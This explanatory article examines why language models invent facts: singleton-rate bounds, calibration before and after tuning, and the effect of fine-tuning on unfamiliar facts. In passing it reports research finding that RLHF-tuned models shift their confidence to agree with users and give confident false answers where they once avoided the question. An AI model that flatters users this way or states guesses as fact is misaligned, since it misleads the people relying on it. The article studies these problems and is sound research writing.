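This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training has run long enough to find it. The model need not know much, since a model that gives every possible statement the same probability also has a δ of zero. Before tuning, GPT-4 was also well calibrated when tested on multiple-choice questions.

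### Counting the facts that appear once

To work out how high the misclassification rate is, which Theorem 1 leaves unspecified, Kalai and colleagues use a simplified setting of "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and no answer gives any clue to another. Ordinary text sometimes contains the answer to a question and sometimes contains an abstention. Birthdays without the year nearly fit this setting, because knowing one person's birthday is almost no help in guessing anyone else's.

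The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training data consist of ten sentences that give birthdays: five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two local councillors. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though the councillors are half of the people mentioned.

This rate estimates how much is missing from the training data. If you remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. The chance that an eleventh sentence would be about someone new should therefore be roughly 20%. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

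Singletons matter because they show how many other birthdays the training data left out, and a calibrated model has to invent those missing birthdays. The result does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong. A model may well reproduce a birthday that appeared only once in its training data.

Because a birthday missing from the training data cannot influence training, the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats it as drawn at random afterward. Whichever dates the classifier accepts for that person, it will then be wrong half the time on average. Doubling this, as in Theorem 1, gives an expected error rate equal to the share of questions whose answers are missing.

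The full result is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The theorem also has a second half, which limits how much better the bound could be. There is a calibrated model, with a δ of zero, for which with the same probability

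error rate ≤ s − s/(E′ + 1) + 13/√N

where E′ is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. This model memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and picks at random for the rest. It also abstains on unseen questions as often as ordinary text does.

The table gives both limits for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and perfect calibration. The 20% is an example from Kalai and colleagues, not a measurement.

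| Training examples | Floor for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 100 million examples, the theorem's lower bound is reduced from the 20% singleton rate by 0.5 percentage points for the 364 wrong dates and by 1.5 points for the term with N. With one million examples, the term with N subtracts 11.8 points. With 100,000, it is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no lower bound.

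A smaller training set does not make a model more truthful, though. Much of the reduction at one million comes from simplifying the formula. The supplement merges two corrections into one larger term. Kept separate, they add up to only 3.9 points, which would leave a floor of about 15.5%.

Miscalibration comes straight off the floor. With 100 million examples and a δ of 5 points, the floor falls from 18% to 13%.

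The 2023 version is no use for birthdays because its bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the bound drops by 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound works for statements with far more false versions, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

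Training on text that contains plenty of "I don't know" would not remove the problem. Writers use these words when they don't know something themselves, which doesn't indicate whether the fact is missing from the model's training data. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers did, but not specifically on the questions where it has no information.

### Tests on films and invented biographies

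Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough that the researchers could control every fact. "Monofact" is another word for singleton.

Miao and Kearns first tested bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each made up of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated, then had each model generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false facts rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false facts could stay below the singleton rate without contradicting the theorem.

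This is weaker support than it may seem. A bigram model can easily start with one film and finish with another, because it predicts each item from only the previous one. A high singleton rate also means more distinct films in a training set of the same size, and so more chances to mix them up. The experiment can't separate errors caused by this mixing from errors caused by the missing facts that the theory is about.

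Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small pretrained models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again wrote fewer false biographies when it was low.

They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. For the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and wrote them more often, leaving less probability for invented ones. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The drop fits the theorem, which allows a lower error rate when δ is larger.

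With GPT-2, repeating examples in the last stage increased hallucination in both versions, whereas repeating them in the first stage reduced it by 8–10%. With T5, only late repetition helped. The theorem allows either result because it sets a minimum error rate but does not guarantee that a miscalibrated model will reach it. Most chatbots use the same general design as GPT-2, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to how the method would affect them.

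Kalai and colleagues write that these experiments largely corroborate the relationship. The two groups are not entirely independent, since the journal *PNAS* lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

### Rare facts in real training data

Counting facts in a real training set is much harder, because the same fact can be worded in many ways across billions of sentences. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They compared these counts with base models' answers, using two large sets of questions and several training sets.

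BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten matching documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions weren't simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a smaller model, deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents and barely changed on those that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which could account for some of the drop.

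The counts are rough because only 33% of 300 matching documents checked contained enough information to answer the question. Ten matches may therefore mean about three documents that state the fact, which is still more than one. The memorising model in Theorem 3 would get all such questions right, while BLOOM got about three quarters of them wrong, so real base models make many errors that the singleton bound doesn't require.

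*LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps of pretraining and likewise found that it recalled frequent facts better. But frequency alone did not determine which facts the model learned or forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter, as may the different ways the text refers to a person or place.

Adding more training text does not easily fix this problem. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training sets, including Wikipedia and several collections of web pages, and found that questions with few matching documents in one set usually had few in the others. The rank correlations between sets were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order of questions.

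### Why invented citations need another explanation

The singleton account doesn't explain the nonexistent papers and books that chatbots became notorious for citing. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors want people to find their work. A paper's title usually appears on the author's web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Few titles should be singletons, so the bound doesn't predict that a model will make them up. The same probably applies to Kalai's dissertation, unlike his birthday.

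Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models. A database built from the training text could list every title correctly, but a neural network has to fit the titles into the same weights as everything else it learns. They illustrate the general problem with an old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his", but the model makes the same prediction for both because its only input is "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it will get at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it trains on.

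If limited capacity causes invented citations, larger models should invent fewer. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated system to check the title, authors, year and other details. They fitted the scores of 16 of the models to the formula

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are fitted constants. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74–94% within single model families. In the Llama family, a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. Ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08.

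Smith, Shock and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the interference. They say the data are consistent with this mechanism but don't rule out others. They also asked the models for only a list of references, which discouraged them from declining to answer. Only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal.

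The theory is hard to prove wrong after the fact because it has two explanations for invented facts. A poor model can explain those of a common kind, and incomplete data can explain those of a rare kind. But the explanations make different predictions. A larger network should get more citations right from the same training text, whereas no network of any size can recall a birthday that the text never contained.

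### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors. Real web text contains plenty, and a model can repeat them, which should raise a base model's error rate further. Kalai and colleagues don't prove this formally.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact can be written in only one way, but a birthday can appear as "March 7", "7 March" or "the seventh of March". This splits the probability of the right answer among several wordings, each of which may fall below the threshold even if the model knows the date. The researchers expect this to lead to more hallucination. Varied wording also makes singletons hard to count, since two sentences that state the same fact may share almost no words.

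The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more. When facts do follow a pattern, a model may make fewer errors than the bound suggests. A model that has never seen the score of a particular football match can still guess 2–1, which will be right far more often than one time in 365. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point with their lunch example. If many people eat the same thing in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and will invent fewer false lunches.

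The bound also depends on E, the number of possible wrong answers. If the question is which of two teams won, E is 1 and the term 2/E is 2, or 200 percentage points, so Theorem 3 gives no floor. With nine wrong answers, the term is still 22 points, more than the singleton rate in the example. The theorem is useful for exact dates, full names and titles, but not for questions with few possible answers.

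The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. Higher rates are likely on a test of obscure questions. But if most users ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training text, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

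### Why tuning can escape the bound

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* states that its result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 preprint gives the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

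The same is true of an ideal tuned assistant. Suppose it gives every birthday in its training data and abstains on the rest. With a singleton rate of 20%, about 20% of the questions concern birthdays that the training data left out. Ordinary text would contain a date in those cases, but the assistant abstains, so its δ is about 20 points. Subtracting δ from the 18% floor leaves nothing, so the theorem permits an error rate of zero. Pretraining would penalise such a model for failing to predict the dates in ordinary text, but tuning can use a different objective that rewards it for abstaining.

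The theorem doesn't show that tuning will succeed. The assistant has to abstain on the right questions without a list of what its training data contained. If it abstained on a random half of all questions, its wrong answers would fall from 20% to 10%, but its correct answers would also fall, from 80% to 40%. To do better, it needs an internal sign that separates remembered dates from invented ones. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found such signs in a model's internal activity, in its token probabilities and in its answers to follow-up questions.

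## GPT-3 and GPT-4 measured before and after tuning

OpenAI researchers Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published the experiments behind the company's claim that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

Those rates cover "closed-domain" tasks, in which the prompt supplies a text and the output should contain nothing from outside it, so they do not measure how well either model recalls facts. Contractors read each output and marked whether it contained made-up information. If a model summarised a review of *Cry Pretty* and added the correct date of its Gold certification, that would count as a hallucination, because the date wasn't in the review. A false birthday given in reply to an ordinary question would not be counted. In a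 sample of customers' prompts, 12.4% were open questions of that kind, 4.2% were requests for summaries, and 2.6% were questions about a supplied text.

GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because most of the test prompts were instructions that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, and a base model may continue an instruction instead of following it. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but to GPT-3 with an introduction in only 71%. The 41% figure is for plain GPT-3, so some of the improvement may come from InstructGPT recognizing the task.

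### The supervised model invented least

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 in two stages, and the results for each stage are more informative than the overall fall. The paper plots them as bars. OpenAI's announcement of January 2022 gave numbers, averaged over three model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT (supervised fine-tuning and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
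| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The supervised model did best on closed-domain tasks, and RLHF then more than doubled its rate of made-up content. The supervised stage therefore accounts for the whole improvement between the first and last columns, and comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that RLHF reduced hallucination here. The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, possibly because OpenAI trained versions of the RLHF model with and without some pretraining text mixed in.

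One possible explanation is the instructions given to the raters. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first when they ranked outputs for training, but truthfulness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on rankings that put helpfulness first could easily score a fuller summary with one unsupported detail above a less detailed but accurate one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

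On TruthfulQA the order is different. Supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the score, and RLHF doubled it.

### Why TruthfulQA says little about invented dates

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, many of them chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. The questions use misconceptions and familiar phrases that make a false answer tempting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two examples from a multiple-choice version. GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" over the proverb when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis, the son of an actor, it chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins.

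A model that answers "Presley" is following a very strong association in its training text. It invents a birthday, by contrast, when the text contains too little about the person to favour any date. Tuning can teach a general preference for careful answers over popular ones, which will help with many misconceptions at once, including ones absent from the tuning data. But that preference will not produce the birthday of an obscure councillor.

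Abstaining when unsure would help with both problems, and one of the InstructGPT experiments looked at this. Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain of the answer. Under this instruction, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood. This is better evidence about invented facts than the headline score, although the questions were still mostly about misconceptions.

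GPT-4's results followed the same pattern as InstructGPT's. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF improved its score substantially. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy. Both models had been tuned, so the lead could come from better pretraining.

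*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reported that tuning lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25% across several models and two methods of preference tuning. It used the multiple-choice version of the test, with four or five options per question. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. OpenAI's supervised model also declined slightly, but the paper's results for preference tuning conflict with OpenAI's. The most likely reason is that the outcome depends on what the raters rewarded, which was not necessarily truth.

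### Fewer unanswered questions and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about tuning in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared base and tuned models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open multilingual BLOOM. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of supplied information. The tasks ranged from very easy to very hard for people, and the researchers worded each in several ways.

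The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. As a result, wrong answers made up a larger share of the replies that were not correct. The tuned models still made mistakes on some questions that people found easy. In a separate study, people who checked the outputs often accepted wrong answers as right.

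The avoidance category included "I don't know", but also replies that went off topic or failed to address the question. If a small base model responds to a geography question with three more geography questions, that counts as avoidance but doesn't show caution. Tuning teaches a model to answer what the user asked, so this kind of avoidance should disappear even if the model handles uncertainty the same way as before. The fall in avoidance therefore overstates how much honesty was lost.

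The wrong answers are still a drawback, because a reader can see that a rambling reply is useless but may believe a fluent false one. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how the reader weighs correct answers against false ones, as with tuned version B in the invented table earlier.

The study also shows a trend more clearly than its cause, because size, training data and tuning all changed between versions of the GPT models. BLOOM allows a cleaner comparison, because each tuned model (called BLOOMZ) has a base model of the same size. But BLOOMZ went through only supervised fine-tuning on existing language tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of RLHF. The addition and anagram tasks also don't involve recalling dates or names. The results support the claim that tuning can turn non-answers into false answers, but they don't give a rate for invented facts.

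### Calibration before and after RLHF

The second before-and-after comparison in the GPT-4 report has caused more argument than the first. OpenAI tested the base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each assigned to the options A, B, C and D. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, but the tuned model's did not. OpenAI wrote in the caption that the tuning "hurts calibration significantly".

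The usual summary of such a plot is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, the accuracies are 75% and 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. The first group has 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points. GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.7 points before tuning to 7.4 after.

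Tuning changed the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, but not its average accuracy. Across the exams that OpenAI tried, the base and tuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic examined this before OpenAI did. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced a method called P(True), in which the model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true. The probability it assigns to "True" serves as its confidence. Most later research on whether a model's probabilities can identify its made-up answers starts from this work.

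### Why the probabilities change

A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer will look miscalibrated, even if its estimate of the odds is accurate. Suppose a question has two candidate dates, and the evidence in the model's weights accurately supports the first at 60% and the second at 40%. Let q be the probability that the model writes the first date.

The average pretraining loss on such questions is

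−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, so pretraining teaches the model to write the first date 60% of the time. Now suppose that tuning gives a reward of 1 for a correct date and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the best policy under this reward is to write the first date every time, although that date is right only 60% of the time.

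The training objective for InstructGPT includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, which prevents the probability from going all the way to 100%. Leaving aside the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in, the best solution has the form

tuned probability ∝ supervised probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model is as uncertain as the language model, it might score the two dates 0.6 and 0.4. With a β of 0.05 (all these numbers are invented), the odds in favour of the first date rise from 1.5 to about 82, and its probability from 60% to 98.8%. A modest preference has turned into near certainty, and the model has learned nothing about the date.

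This change would reduce false answers. The base model picks each answer as often as the probability it assigns to it, so it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while the tuned model is right almost 60% of the time. Tuning can therefore worsen calibration and still reduce false dates, so a drop in calibration alone is not evidence that tuning made a model hallucinate more.

The drawback is that the tuned model's probabilities no longer reflect the uncertainty. If you ask the base model the same question 20 times, you will see both dates and can tell that the answer is uncertain. The tuned model will probably write the same date every time, so a program that detects made-up answers by checking whether they vary would miss this one.

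### Should a truthful model be miscalibrated?

Kalai and colleagues argue that tuned models "should be poorly calibrated". A model can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by abstaining, which raises its miscalibration term δ.

In a talk on the theory, Vempala cited the GPT-4 report as an example, because tuning there reduced both hallucination and calibration. The report is consistent with the theory, but its calibration plot is weak support. The plot comes from questions with four fixed options, where the model could not abstain, so the loss of calibration must have a cause other than abstention, such as the sharpening described above. The theorem's measure also differs from the ECE. It compares the model with ordinary text at a single probability threshold, while the ECE compares confidence with correctness at every level, so a model could do badly on one and well on the other.

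An ideal assistant would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense but still have useful confidence. It would abstain on unfamiliar birthdays, and when it put a 70% probability on an answer, it would be right 70% of the time. The mathematics does not prevent a developer from achieving both.

One way to test how much information tuning destroys is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If a single temperature repairs the calibration across many questions, tuning has mostly made the original probabilities more extreme. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with an RLHF model that looked badly calibrated, and one temperature change fixed most of the problem.

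But stretching can't explain everything. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user. The evidence is the same in both cases, so no single temperature would correct both. The paper also notes that RLHF can teach models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Both effects are distortions rather than a sensible decision to give the best guess.

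### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because a single token holds the whole answer. A chatbot usually answers in a sentence, and it can word the same date in several ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated over meanings.

For each question, the researchers showed the model five example questions with answers, then sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. For most factual questions, another language model reduced each response to a short standard answer. The share of the most common answer served as the model's confidence, as in the earlier repeated-question test on SimpleQA, but here answers with the same meaning counted together.

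They ran more than 650 such evaluations on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four test sets covered facts (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two covered mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, either in a few words or in a full sentence. Size made no noticeable difference to calibration, even below a billion parameters. A well-calibrated model can still give many false answers. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

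#### Why training on tokens would produce it

The proposed explanation extends the argument for why pretraining keeps the theorem's δ small. If a model is 70% confident in a group of answers but right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, but have only partial theoretical support for this.

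The model writes one token at a time, so to make "October 23" less likely in every wording, it has to adjust the probabilities for the first token. It can do this only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. The theory therefore predicts that calibration will be good for direct answers and poor when the model has to reason its way to a result it can't predict in advance.

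The experimental results were consistent with this. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when answering immediately became underconfident when they worked through the steps first. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a smaller share of the 50 responses than its accuracy would justify. The researchers also trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's spread of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

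The theory also predicts that supervised fine-tuning needn't harm calibration, because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, whereas preference tuning may harm it because it uses a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base and supervised versions were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it separates the two stages, which OpenAI's plot could not do.

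The researchers expect TruthfulQA to be an exception. The theory applies when the questions resemble the training text and have the answers one would predict from it. TruthfulQA doesn't meet this condition because its questions were selected for popular misconceptions, so the most common answer is often wrong.

### Using the base model to check the tuned one

If the base model still has good estimates of uncertainty, a developer could use them to judge the tuned model's answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. In the first, the tuned model writes an answer, and the base model takes the question and answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score.

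This requires running a second large model on every answer. The second method avoids most of that computation. Tan and colleagues trained a small linear layer to estimate the base model's state from the tuned model's final internal state, then calculated the probabilities using only the base model's output layer. Neither method needs answers that people have marked as right or wrong.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points for three tuned models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The last column shows an alternative method that fits a single temperature to human-labeled answers.

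| Tuned model | Test | Own token probabilities | P(True) | Checked by base model | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 17.3 | 24.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| | Natural Questions | 45.3 | 44.4 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 34.1 | 21.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| | Natural Questions | 55.6 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 21.2 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
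| | Natural Questions | 44.0 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 7.4 |

Across five test sets, the full base-model check reduced the ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other method that needs no labels. The version that uses less compute reduced it by 35.3%. P(True), the method from 2022, gave mixed results on these tuned models and was worse than the raw probabilities for Llama on TriviaQA.

The results were much worse on Natural Questions, where the confidence scores were still off by 23 to 32 points after the correction. One likely reason is that the method averages the token probabilities. In the invented *Cry Pretty* example, the probabilities of the date's three parts average 43%, but the probability of the whole date is 2.7%. Easy tokens can keep the average high even when the token that determines the answer is improbable, and a longer sentence around the date would add more easy tokens.

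The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement with the Mistral results. Tan and colleagues found that every stage of tuning harmed Olmo 2's calibration, including supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning gives a model a standard way to phrase its answers, which raises the average token probability even if the model's uncertainty about the fact has not fallen. Nakkiran and colleagues' measure does not depend on phrasing, so their result is the better guide to whether supervised fine-tuning changes a model's uncertainty about facts. It would be more convincing if it covered more than one model family.

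The fitted temperature had the lowest ECE in five of the six rows, which suggests that much of the damage from tuning is a simple change of scale. But a method can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 40% of the time, a program that attaches "40% confident" to every answer has an ECE of zero, yet it can't tell true dates from false ones. Tan and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which improves when a method separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on Natural Questions, checking with the base model lowered the Brier score from 0.39 to 0.23, and the fitted temperature lowered it to 0.17.

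None of these corrections changes what the tuned model writes. To show users fewer false dates, a developer would have to withhold answers below some confidence level, which would also remove some correct ones.

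## Supervised tuning on unfamiliar facts, and how a tuned model comes to say "I don't know"

The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning can look up facts that the model may never have seen during pretraining, such as a local councillor's birthday. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training on such examples teaches a model to make up answers, even though the examples are correct.

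The Decoder reported two of Schulman's examples. If the tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", the model almost certainly has that fact already, so it only learns to state facts it has. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and *Solo* never appeared in the pretraining text, the model has nothing in its weights to connect with the answer but still learns to give a film title.

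Conversely, if the example reply is "I don't know" but the model has the fact, training teaches it to withhold that fact. The Decoder instead attributes withholding to training on incorrect answers, which should have a similar effect. The writers usually can't tell which facts a model has, so they can't easily avoid either mistake. Using a larger model to write the examples doesn't help, and Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more.

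Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. "Behavior cloning" means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and the problem arises whenever the demonstrator has information that the model lacks. The best possible imitation then follows the formula

P(reply) = Σ P(reply | fact) × P(fact)

where the sum runs over everything the missing fact could be. For a birthday, this amounts to drawing a date from the model's own probabilities and then writing it as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

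A base model does much the same thing, for the reasons Kalai and Vempala gave. But ordinary text contains some admissions of ignorance, while demonstrations written by people with search engines may contain almost none. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, took up Schulman's argument after wondering why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations.

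### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on how tuning a model on unfamiliar facts affects it. The experiment used the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a family of five Google models. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and were about things like a person's birthplace or a band's record label.

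The researchers first had to find out which questions the base model could already answer. For each type of question, they wrote ten prompts, every one containing four example questions and answers. With each prompt they collected one answer at temperature zero and 16 sampled answers, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

| Group | How often the base model was right | Example | Share of questions |
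|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, at temperature zero | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, at temperature zero | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only in sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

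The boundary between weakly known and unknown facts is a little blurred. If the right answer had a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, all 160 samples would miss it about 20% of the time. Some answers are also easier to guess than others. The base model never produced the right answer for 53% of the training questions about birthplaces, compared with only 5% of those about which country something is in. A place's name often gives away its country, so some of the "known" countries may be correct guesses.

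Still, the unknown group seems to contain mostly facts the model really lacked. When the researchers tested tuned models on unknown questions not in the tuning data, none got more than 3.2% right.

### Learning the unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built tuning sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100%. They trained a model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it could reproduce every answer in the set. Test questions covered different facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

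The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. This matters because developers often use early stopping, in which they test the model on separate questions during training and keep the version that does best. Here the best version came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts in its tuning set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

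Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. Early-stopped models scored nearly the same when trained on the same tuning sets with those facts removed. After 50 epochs, however, models trained on unknown facts did clearly worse than models trained on only the known part of the same set, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

The table shows how large the damage can be when the tuning set is drawn from a single group. It gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, first for the whole test and then for highly known questions only.

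| Facts in the tuning set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

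After memorising 6,142 unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly at temperature zero. With the natural mix, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, it failed on only 4.5%. A typical tuning set with some unfamiliar facts is therefore much less harmful than the worst case.

The best tuning set contained maybe-known facts, which the model recalls unreliably. A model tuned on them answered 69.9% of maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model tuned on highly known facts. Tuning on maybe-known facts seems to make a model better at recalling other facts of that kind. In this way, supervised fine-tuning can reduce false answers without adding facts or abstentions.

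Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to the test scores after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ set size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ set size)

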